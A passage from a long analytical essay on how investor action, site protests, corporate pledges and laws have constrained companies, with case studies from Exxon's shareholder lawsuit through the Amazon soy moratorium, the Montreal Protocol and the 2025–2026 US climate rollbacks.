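In January 2024 Exxon sued two small investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over their shareholder proposal that it cut emissions faster. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. A Texas judge dismissed the case in June, after Arjuna had promised not to file on the subject again. Exxon kept the proposal off its ballot without winning a judgment, and other small investors learned that they could be sued for filing one.

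Federal policy then moved in the companies' favour. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped answering most requests from companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In August 2026 they stopped answering any, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Rule 14a-8 still applies, but a company can now exclude a proposal based on its own reading of the rule, and a shareholder who disagrees has to sue.

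Some shareholders have sued companies for excluding their proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in a single month, against fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. AT&T settled one that New York City's pension fund had brought over a proposal on workforce diversity data. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in July that the new policy "did not create the chaos that many feared", citing only six lawsuits and a rate of exclusions in line with earlier years, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Six lawsuits are a lot by historical standards but very few compared with the hundreds of proposals filed each year. Most small shareholders cannot afford to sue.

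On 16 September 2026 the commission proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and intrudes on state corporate law. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would determine how shareholder proposals are handled. Supporters of the rule reply in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that the Securities Exchange Act gives the commission broad power over proxy statements. State law could be much less generous to shareholders. Under a 2025 Texas statute, some listed companies can require anyone filing a proposal to own $1 million of their shares or 3 percent of the votes. Opponents of the repeal were still lobbying Congress on 1 December (McRitchie 2026, *Lobby Day*).

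Other shareholders have become less supportive too. Investors submitted about 789 proposals of all kinds in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season*. About 7 percent of those that reached a vote won a majority, half the 2025 rate. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year. About a fifth of the proposals voted on came from the opposite political camp and attacked companies' environmental and social policies, and none of those passed.

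Banks and fund managers retreated from their collective climate promises over the same period. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, had pledged to bring their lending into line with net zero emissions by 2050. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican officials accused such groups of conspiring against fossil fuel companies. The alliance closed in October 2025. BlackRock left the equivalent body for fund managers in January 2025, which suspended its work a few days later. If losing bank loans hurts companies more than losing other finance, these exits matter more than any university's sale of shares. The banks could leave without penalty because their pledges were voluntary.

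### The five questions applied

Divestment places no enforceable limit on a company unless it helps to produce a law. The sanctions that the US Congress imposed on South Africa did bind companies, but how much divestment contributed to them is unknown.

A successful shareholder proposal produces a weak limit on a company, usually a promise to report something. While Rule 14a-8 lasts, a court can enforce the right to a vote, but no court will make the board carry out a precatory (non-binding) proposal that wins. A company that breaks the resulting promise therefore loses only some goodwill among its shareholders, and a later board can drop the promise. Successful proposals do change conduct modestly, and the best evidence for this concerns disclosure.

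Board seats give investors more power, because the company cannot ignore the election result and new directors can overrule management. But the new directors share that power with the rest of the board, and shareholders can vote them out a year later. Winning seats also gives investors influence over only one company at a time. State-owned producers such as Saudi Aramco hold much larger reserves than Exxon and have no activist shareholders, so they could have sold more if Exxon had cut its output.

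## When has opposition at a site stopped a project?

Opposing a particular plant or pipeline can hurt a company more directly than selling its shares. Opponents can raise the cost of a project by delaying construction while the company pays interest on its loans. They can also ask a public body to refuse a permit, and a refusal can end the project.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a company has borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent interest and spent it on a half-built power station. It needs one more year and another $2 billion, which for simplicity it pays on the last day. The finished plant will be worth $4.5 billion. If nothing goes wrong, the first loan grows to $2.2 billion, the plant costs $4.2 billion in all, and the company gains $300 million.

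If a lawsuit stops work for two years, the first loan grows for three years instead of one, to about $2.66 billion. The plant then costs $4.66 billion, and the company loses about $160 million. Any delay longer than about 16 months causes a loss.

But the company will probably still finish the plant, because it cannot recover the $2 billion it has already spent, and spending another $2 billion will give it a plant worth $4.5 billion. Opponents who win a two-year delay hurt the owner without stopping the project. They may, however, stop the next project, because lenders who have seen one such loss will charge more or refuse to lend.

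If a public body refuses a permit, the company cannot build at that site, however much it spends, though it can apply again when different officials are in charge or build elsewhere. Large projects, from pipelines to data centres, usually need several permits, and one refusal can be enough to stop them. In August 2026 the federal government approved a tunnel for Enbridge's Line 5 oil pipeline in Michigan, but Enbridge still could not go ahead quickly because Michigan's highest court had just ordered state regulators to redo their environmental review (Soraghan, *Trump admin approves Michigan tunnel for oil pipeline*, 2026).

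### Why similar protests had different results

In the 1970s, movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany made similar demands but got very different results. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, traced the differences to the state's openness and capacity. Openness is how easily outsiders can get their demands into policy-making, which depends on things like the number of parties and the legislature's independence from the executive. Capacity is how well a government can carry out the policies it chooses. A centralised state with control over industry has more capacity, and independent courts reduce it.

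Sweden's political system was open to opponents of nuclear power, and its government had a strong capacity to carry out policy. Opponents worked through parties and a 1980 referendum, and the government changed its policy. The American system was also open, but power was divided among agencies, states and courts. Opponents used hearings and lawsuits to delay plants, but they did not win a national decision against nuclear power.

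France and West Germany both had fairly closed political systems, so opponents there relied more on mass demonstrations and occupations. The French state had the capacity to build anyway, and did. In West Germany, courts and state governments could hold up the national programme, which led to a stalemate much like the American one. Openness therefore shaped how people protested, but whether they could delay a plant depended more on the state's capacity to carry out its plans.

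Kitschelt's comparison has only one country for each combination, so it cannot rule out other explanations. France, for example, had little coal or oil of its own, and its state-owned utility could borrow more easily than a private American one. There were also exceptions, such as the planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany, which François Mitterrand cancelled after winning the presidency in 1981.

Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compares 18 rich countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Kolb found that four factors mattered: political institutions, public opinion, conflict among elites and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which factor mattered most depended on what the movement was asking for.

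### Wyhl, Seabrook and Shoreham

In February 1975, just after work began on a reactor at Wyhl in south-west Germany, local farmers and winegrowers occupied the site. Police removed them, but a few days later about 28,000 people retook the site, and some stayed for months. A court in Freiburg suspended the permit that spring, and in 1977 it ruled that the design needed stronger protection against a burst reactor vessel.

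A higher court overturned that ruling in 1982, so the utility could have built the plant. By then electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected. In 1983 the state's premier announced that the region would not need the Wyhl plant for another ten years, and the utility never built it. The occupation and the first court's ruling had delayed construction until the case for the plant had weakened.

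At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested 1,414 protesters who occupied the site in 1977. The owners had planned two reactors for just under $1 billion. They abandoned the second and spent about $6.5 billion on the first, which began commercial operation in 1990. Opponents helped to bankrupt the lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, in 1988. Delay was especially expensive for the company because a 1979 state law barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction.

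The Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island in New York, is the clearest case of a public refusal. About 15,000 people demonstrated there in June 1979, without stopping construction. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March led federal regulators to require emergency plans for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County's legislature concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

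The utility finished Shoreham anyway, for more than $5 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $75 million. In 1989 it agreed to sell the plant for one dollar to a public authority that would dismantle it. In return the state, which controlled the utility's prices, let it raise them, so customers paid for much of a plant that never operated commercially.

Protests only partly explain these results. New York's regulators found that the Shoreham utility had wasted about $1.4 billion through poor management. American electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year before 1973 and less than half as fast afterward, while interest rates rose steeply. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, many at sites with no famous protest, and completed none of those they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident then led to new safety rules, which forced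 owners to modify half-built plants. It also gave the county government at Shoreham a way to oppose the plant, by refusing to take part in emergency planning. Massachusetts tried the same refusal against Seabrook, just across its border, but federal regulators changed their rules to accept a utility's own emergency plan.

### How long the nuclear phase-outs lasted

Unlike a refusal at a single site, a national phase-out covers a whole industry, but legislatures have reversed several phase-outs. Sweden's parliament responded to the 1980 referendum by setting 2010 as the deadline for closing the last nuclear reactor, but in 2010 it voted to let utilities replace old reactors. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed most of it in 2025. Germany legislated for a phase-out in 2002, extended its reactors' lives in 2010, and returned to a phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011.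 It closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

These closures harmed health and the climate. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept running the reactors it shut after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, and judged that the lower risk of a nuclear accident was worth much less.

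Emissions also rose after two American nuclear closures that protesters did not cause. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety problems and burned more coal instead. Edson Severnini found that babies born afterwards in the most affected areas weighed about 5 percent less. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found that carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 9 million tons in the year after California's San Onofre plant stopped running in 2012 because of faulty equipment.

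All three studies are about plants that were already running, with fossil-fuel plants ready to replace them. They apply less to Wyhl, because the utility there would have had another decade or more to choose a substitute.

### Keystone XL and Dakota Access

The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried oil from Alberta towards refineries on the Texas coast. It needed a permit from the US president because it would cross the border. Its developer, now called TC Energy, proposed it in 2008, and Canada's regulator approved it in 2010. Opponents in the United States made it a test of whether a president would act on climate change, and police arrested protesters outside the White House.

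Barack Obama refused the Keystone XL pipeline twice, Donald Trump reinstated its permit, and Joe Biden revoked that permit on his first day in office in 2021, according to The Canadian Press' *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama* (2026). TC Energy abandoned the project a few months later. Protesters had made the pipeline matter to two presidents, but its approval depended on who was president.

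That made the constraint binding but easy to reverse. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up large energy projects and said that Keystone XL would now go ahead. According to Associated Press' *Fact Focus* (2026), the original version is unlikely to be built. But the pipeline company South Bow has proposed a replacement that would reuse about 150 kilometres of Keystone XL pipe already in the ground in Canada. Its customers have committed to 465,000 barrels a day for 20 years, and Trump has granted a border permit to the company that would build the American section. South Bow's chief executive told analysts that the company needed "permit durability" before investing. Canadian oil production kept growing without Keystone XL, as producers used other routes.

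The Dakota Access pipeline runs from North Dakota to Illinois and passes under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. Thousands of people camped near the crossing in 2016 and 2017 to protect the tribe's water supply. In December 2016, under Obama, the Army Corps of Engineers declined to grant the easement that the developer, Energy Transfer, needed to cross the river. Trump took office the next month and told the Corps to hurry. It granted the easement in February 2017, and oil was flowing by the middle of the year.

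In 2020 a federal judge ordered a fuller environmental review and cancelled the Dakota Access Pipeline's easement, but an appeals court let the pipeline keep running. The Corps finished the review and granted a new easement in May 2026, nine years after oil began to flow. The tribe filed another lawsuit in October, according to KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026).

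Biden cancelled Keystone XL but left Dakota Access running. One difference is that TC Energy had built only a small part of Keystone XL, whereas Energy Transfer had finished Dakota Access and was moving about half a million barrels of oil a day through it. Opponents of Dakota Access have won several court rulings since 2017, but the oil has kept flowing.

Energy Transfer also sued Greenpeace over the protests. In 2025 a North Dakota jury found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against Energy Transfer and published false statements about it, and awarded the company about $667 million. The judge reduced this to $345 million and, on 2 November 2026, refused a new trial, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace said it would appeal to the state Supreme Court. It argues that the lawsuit hides that Indigenous people led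 the protests.

Greenpeace International has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, accusing it of using American courts to silence critics. In August the North Dakota judge ordered Greenpeace International to drop any claim in the Dutch case that the American lawsuit had no legal basis, and barred it from seeking money to offset the $345 million award. If the award stands, other national organisations will have good reason to avoid site protests they do not control.

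### How Cambridge regulated genetic engineering

A dispute over one laboratory led the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to regulate recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, often inside bacteria. Scientists had discussed how to do this research safely at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much American biomedical research, issued guidelines. These ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest precautions, to P4, with air locks and showers, and ranked bacteria by how unlikely they were to survive outside a laboratory.

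Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in central Cambridge. Its notice of a public meeting about the building ran in the classified section of a local newspaper and did not mention recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to observe the internal debate. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci. He had fought the university for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

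Vellucci held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that this turned recombinant DNA from a matter of research policy, as scientists had treated it, into a matter of public health. Massachusetts cities had broad powers over anything that might injure public health, so Cambridge could forbid the research if it decided the work was dangerous.

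The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended into 1977. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), which a group of critical scientists published within weeks, complains that the "good faith" moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments and that other work continued. Several other accounts describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to the pause. The moratorium seems to have been closer to a voluntary commitment under threat than to a ban.

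The council also set up a review board of residents. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained that he had kept research biologists off it because scientists disagreed about the danger, and he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken sides. He appointed, among others, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. The members met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides. They unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the federal ones.

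On 7 February 1977 the council passed those rules by 9 votes to 0. Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for them. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) differed from the federal guidelines in several ways:

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH funding | Anyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
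| Outside oversight | NIH | NIH for the work it funded, plus a city committee that reviewed proposals and visited laboratories |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory |
| P3 experiments | Some could use standard laboratory bacteria | All had to use specially weakened bacteria |
| Riskier experiments | Most allowed with stronger precautions | Banned |
| If NIH later relaxed a precaution | Researchers could follow the new rule | The city committee had to approve each experiment |

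Laboratories also had to train all their staff, put a technician and a community representative on their safety committees, and try to detect whether experimental bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Harvard could easily have afforded a penalty of $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, but the power to close a laboratory was a much more serious threat.

Harvard pressed Congress for national standards that would override local ones, but Congress passed no such law. In 1981 Cambridge extended its regulations to cover private companies. The city once accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, which made them inactive, and the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask the city to restore them, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025).

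Biogen wanted the rules because it had to finance buildings. Lending for a laboratory is riskier if the city might stop allowing the work within ten years, just as uncertain permits made lending for nuclear plants riskier. Settled rules reduce that risk. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own regulations. About 130 biotechnology firms now hold permits in Cambridge, according to Cambridge Day (2026), and the committee that the council created in 1977 still exists. The nearby universities would have attracted many of those firms anyway, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry away.

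Campaigners in Cambridge had advantages that most others lack. Harvard and MIT could not easily move, the city already had the legal power to act, and respected scientists disagreed in public. The universities could also accept what the council wanted, because it banned only the most dangerous experiments. The other work resumed after about seven months.

### Intimidation at Huntingdon Life Sciences

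Huntingdon Life Sciences, which had a laboratory near Cambridge, England, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff hitting beagles, and in 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close it. They protested at the laboratory, but put most of their effort into secondary targets: the company's banks, insurers, shareholders and customers.

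Many of these businesses had little at stake in animal testing, and they left. The Royal Bank of Scotland called in its loan in 2001, and the company's insurer withdrew the following year. But some activists had gone beyond protest by sending hoax bombs and threatening people at home, and in 2001 masked attackers beat the company's managing director with pickaxe handles.

The British government then protected the company from the campaign. The Bank of England gave it an account when commercial banks would not, and a government department arranged its insurance. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to use unlawful acts or threats to get a business to cut its ties with an animal research organisation. In 2006 the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which also covered threats against companies connected to a laboratory.

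In the same year an American jury convicted six activists and SHAC's American organisation, and a judge sentenced the activists to between one and six years in prison. In 2009 a British court sentenced seven more activists to between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC disbanded in 2014. Huntingdon Life Sciences, which SHAC had set out to close within three years, merged with another research company in 2015 and continued to test on animals.

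## Which environmental limits came from company pledges, and which from law?

Opponents of a pipeline or a laboratory can usually stop only one project at a time, but campaigners against deforestation, ozone loss and climate change wanted limits on whole industries. They won some limits from companies and others from governments, and several of each kind have since collapsed.

### Home Depot's wood

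In the late 1990s Home Depot was the world's largest lumber retailer. In 1997 the Rainforest Action Network began a campaign to make it stop selling wood from old-growth forests, which have never been heavily logged. Activists picketed its stores and got the code for the intercoms, which they used to tell shoppers about mahogany "ripped from the heart of the Amazon".

In August 1999 Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to favour wood from independently certified forests. Its competitor Lowe's made a similar promise a year later. By Home Depot's figures, its yearly purchases of certified wood grew from about $20 million in 1999 to more than $200 million in 2002, still a small part of the billions of dollars' worth of wood it sold.

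Nobody outside Home Depot could enforce the promise, and the only penalty for breaking it would have been some damage to the company's reputation. The company kept the policy and changed some of its buying. In 2022, though, shareholders with about 65 percent of the votes cast voted to ask the company how it could do more to end deforestation in its supply chain.

In 2008, Congress amended the Lacey Act, an old law against wildlife trafficking, to forbid trade in illegally logged timber. Lumber Liquidators, a flooring chain, pleaded guilty to breaking this law and in 2016 had to pay more than $13 million. The law covers every importer and carries penalties, but a company may still sell old-growth wood if it was logged legally. Home Depot had promised to refuse some wood that the law allowed.

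### The Amazon soy moratorium

In April 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation that traced soy from newly cleared Amazon land, through the trading company Cargill, to chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. McDonald's, a secondary target with a famous brand, joined Greenpeace in pressing the soy traders. In July the traders agreed to a short moratorium on buying soy from newly deforested Amazon land. They kept extending it, and in 2016 they made it indefinite. The final version of the rule covered land cleared after July 2008.

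Traders and environmental groups monitored the farms together. They used satellite images to find land deforested after the cut-off date, checked whether soy was growing there, and matched the fields to property records. Traders then refused to buy from those farms. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that participating companies bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy, so an excluded farmer had few other buyers.

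In 2015 the geographer Holly Gibbs and colleagues published the best-known study of the soy moratorium's results, in the journal *Science*. Before the moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon had directly replaced forest, and by 2014 the share was about 1 percent. The researchers also compared the moratorium with Brazil's Forest Code, which requires Amazon landowners to keep 80 percent of their land as forest. In Mato Grosso, the biggest soy state, they found more than 600 soy farms that had cleared forest illegally, but traders had excluded only 115 farms for breaking the moratorium. A farm that illegally cleared one part of its land could still comply with the moratorium if it planted its soy on another part.

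Farmers could comply cheaply because the Amazon already had 10 to 15 million hectares of cleared land. The soy area more than tripled under the moratorium with little direct loss of forest. Traders could therefore buy more soy every year and still keep their promise, so the concession cost them little too.

It is harder to say how much forest the moratorium saved, because the government also stepped up enforcement between 2004 and 2012, when deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent. In a later study, Gibbs and others tried to separate the two effects and estimated that the moratorium had reduced deforestation by 35 percent in areas at risk from soy, saving 1.8 million hectares in ten years, give or take about half that amount. The moratorium also relied on public satellite data and land registries.

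Critics object that some of the clearing moved elsewhere. The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon, where soy continued to replace native vegetation. Nelson Villoria and colleagues estimated in 2022 that such displacement within Brazil offsets 43 to 50 percent of the deforestation that these soy policies prevent. If that applied to the 1.8 million hectares, the net saving would be about a million hectares, which is still large for a voluntary agreement.

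### How the moratorium ended

Farmers who wanted to clear land legally had always resented the moratorium for going beyond the Forest Code. Mato Grosso passed a law to withdraw tax incentives from companies that took part, and three other states passed similar laws. In April 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court allowed Mato Grosso to withdraw the incentives, according to Reuters' *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'* (2025). The change took effect in January 2026.

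Competition law was a second threat to the soy moratorium. In August 2025 investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, treated the moratorium as a possible cartel and ordered the traders to suspend it. A court blocked the order within days, but the case continued. The moratorium worked because nearly all the big buyers refused the same soy, but that joint refusal also made it look like collusion. Rausch and colleagues later compared prices inside and outside the area the moratorium covered and found no sign that traders had paid farmers less.

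The traders' association and its main members left the Amazon soy pact in January 2026. Sources told Reuters that the companies wanted to keep their tax benefits in Mato Grosso (*Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil*). State auditors had valued those benefits at about 4.7 billion reais, or roughly $840 million, between 2019 and 2024. The state had raised the cost of keeping the pledge until the companies preferred to face Greenpeace's opposition again.

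On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court declared the moratorium constitutional and ordered an end to the competition cases and lawsuits against it. But it also upheld the state laws that punished companies for taking part, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*. Sa Pessoa's *Contradictions found in Brazil’s goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation* notes that the traders' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

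Rausch and colleagues expect the soy moratorium's collapse to cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. Two of the six authors work for Greenpeace and WWF, which helped run the moratorium and defended it in court. Soy growers point out that official deforestation alerts fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, while the moratorium was falling apart (Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). That drop doesn't settle the question, because landowners may take years to respond to a new market and the federal government was still enforcing the Forest Code.

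The moratorium was binding on farmers because those who broke it lost most potential buyers. The traders who enforced it could leave without penalty. The moratorium covered almost the whole industry in one region and changed conduct for nearly two decades, a far better record than most company pledges have.

### CFCs, from spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

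Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs from its products in 1975, and Oregon passed the first state ban the same year. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, wrote that the market for spray cans had shrunk by nearly two-thirds before any federal ban. Switching was easy because pumps and roll-ons worked about as well and other propellants were cheap.

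In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. The ban kept companies that had already switched from going back and forced the others to follow. Neither the boycott nor the ban affected refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or the solvents that electronics factories used. World output of the two main CFCs fell by roughly a quarter between 1974 and 1982, but by 1987 it was almost back to its peak.

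DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. It then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was too weak, and it cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Around the same time the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, won a court-approved deadline for the US government to decide whether to regulate CFCs further. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. Unlike an American rule, a treaty would also restrict DuPont's foreign competitors and create a market for more expensive substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company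 could afford to lose them.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. DuPont's chairman refused to stop production, saying the science did not yet justify it. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely. Governments later tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere.

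| | Consumer rejection, from 1974 | US aerosol ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enforce it | Nobody | Federal agencies | Each member government, plus trade restrictions on countries outside |
| Cost of a breach | Lost sales | Fines of up to $25,000 a day | Penalties under national law |
| Coverage | Household sprays | Nearly all American spray cans | All major uses, eventually in every country |
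| How to undo it | Buy the old sprays again | Write a new federal rule | Leave the treaty on a year's notice and change national law |
| Change in conduct | American spray sales fell sharply | Remaining CFC sprays mostly disappeared, but other uses grew | World CFC use fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 35,000 in 2006 |

Most of the reduction in CFCs came from the treaty, but the earlier steps probably made the treaty easier to win. American companies had shown that they could replace CFCs in sprays, which were a large use, and the United States had a reason to demand that Europe do the same. The treaty also provided money for poorer countries to switch.

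Enforcement has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, a breach that no government had reported. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### The climate bill that failed

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to reduce greenhouse gas emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. The bill relied on cap-and-trade, in which the government caps total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, each allowing one tonne, and reduces the number every year. Trading lets companies make the cuts where they are cheapest. A company that can cut a tonne for $10 does so and sells its spare permit to one that would have to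 spend $50.

Large environmental groups had negotiated the outline of such a law in a coalition with companies including DuPont, General Electric and BP. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. In the Senate it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. BP and two other companies left the coalition in February 2010, the bill's one Republican negotiator dropped out in April, and in July the Democratic leader gave up without holding a vote.

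### Limits under an older law

Campaigners could also seek limits under existing law. In 1999 a group of small organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from cars under the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed in 1970. The agency refused. Massachusetts and other states joined the campaigners in court, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants under the act. In 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, according to the National Law Review.

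The EPA then set binding emission standards for vehicles, starting with the 2012 model year. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty for understating the emissions of more than a million vehicles. Average emissions from new cars fell, although fuel prices and separate fuel-economy standards also contributed.

Limits on power plant emissions had a weaker record. The Supreme Court blocked Barack Obama's 2015 rule before it took effect, and in 2022 it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not force a general shift from coal to cleaner sources. Power companies still cut their emissions by more than the rule would have required, about a decade early, mainly because gas and renewable power had become cheap. The Biden administration issued a narrower rule in 2024.

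### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

Congress weakened several climate laws in 2025. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 consisted mostly of subsidies, but it also charged oil and gas companies for leaking methane. Congress postponed that charge until 2034 and ended many of the subsidies early. It also kept the fuel-economy standards for cars but reduced the penalty for missing them to zero.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and abolished every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks, about six months after formally proposing to do so. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). In September the agency repealed most of the 2024 power plant rule and proposed to remove all remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants. It estimated that the September repeal would save $310 billion, while the proposal would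 directly save only $370 million (EPA 2026). The proposal matters mainly because it would make it harder for a later administration to regulate power plants again.

The agency mainly argues that the Clean Air Act never gave it authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects. If the courts agree, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out, future presidents will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under the act. Only Congress could then restore the power, so the repeal could be harder to reverse than the standards were.

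Twenty-four states have challenged the repeal of the vehicle emission standards, and their case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). To repeal them, the agency had to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court could review. Brazil's soy traders did not have to do any of this when they left the moratorium. But carmakers don't have to meet the standards while the case continues, and they may have designed several years of new models before it ends.

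The repeal could also expose companies to other legal pressure, because the less the federal government regulates, the harder it is to argue that federal law leaves no room for the states. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies under state law for damage from climate change. The federal government supports the companies and has told the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) describes how badly this argument fits with the EPA's claim that the same act gives it no such role.

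So a limit that a public agency can enforce across a whole industry with heavy penalties may still last only as long as one party holds the presidency. The agency removed the limits by reinterpreting the 1970 Clean Air Act, which Congress has not repealed.

### How environmentalism became partisan

The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act 73 to 0 and approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0, but no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, which draws on a longer study by the same group, argues that this partisan split was avoidable. Environmentalism had support from both US parties in the 1980s and still has cross-party support in some European and East Asian democracies.

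In this account, the movement's biggest mistake was to ally itself with Democrats, above all Al Gore, without seeking similar allies among rising Republicans. Two defeats made matters worse. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries, and Republicans campaigned against it before winning the House the following year. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, although the Senate had already voted unanimously against such a treaty. Environmental groups later also sided with Democrats on unrelated issues, which gave conservatives who cared about pollution less reason to join them.

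AI Impacts finds that partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass and did not make environmentalism more popular. Presidents relied on executive action instead, which their successors could undo. The fate of the climate bill and the EPA's standards fits this account well.

The study is less convincing about how much campaigners could have changed. It acknowledges that it rests on a single movement and that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame. American parties were also moving apart on most other issues. And campaigners had a prominent Republican ally in John McCain, who introduced a cap-and-trade bill with a Democrat in 2003 and supported the idea in his 2008 presidential campaign, but he opposed the House bill a year later.

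Rules against CFCs have survived every change of president since Congress wrote the phase-out into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Support from both parties helped to pass them, but they may have lasted mainly because chemical companies had moved on to selling substitutes, so hardly anyone stood to gain from repeal. Coal and oil companies, by contrast, still had their original business to defend.

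## Was the tobacco industry bound by investors, courts or legislatures?

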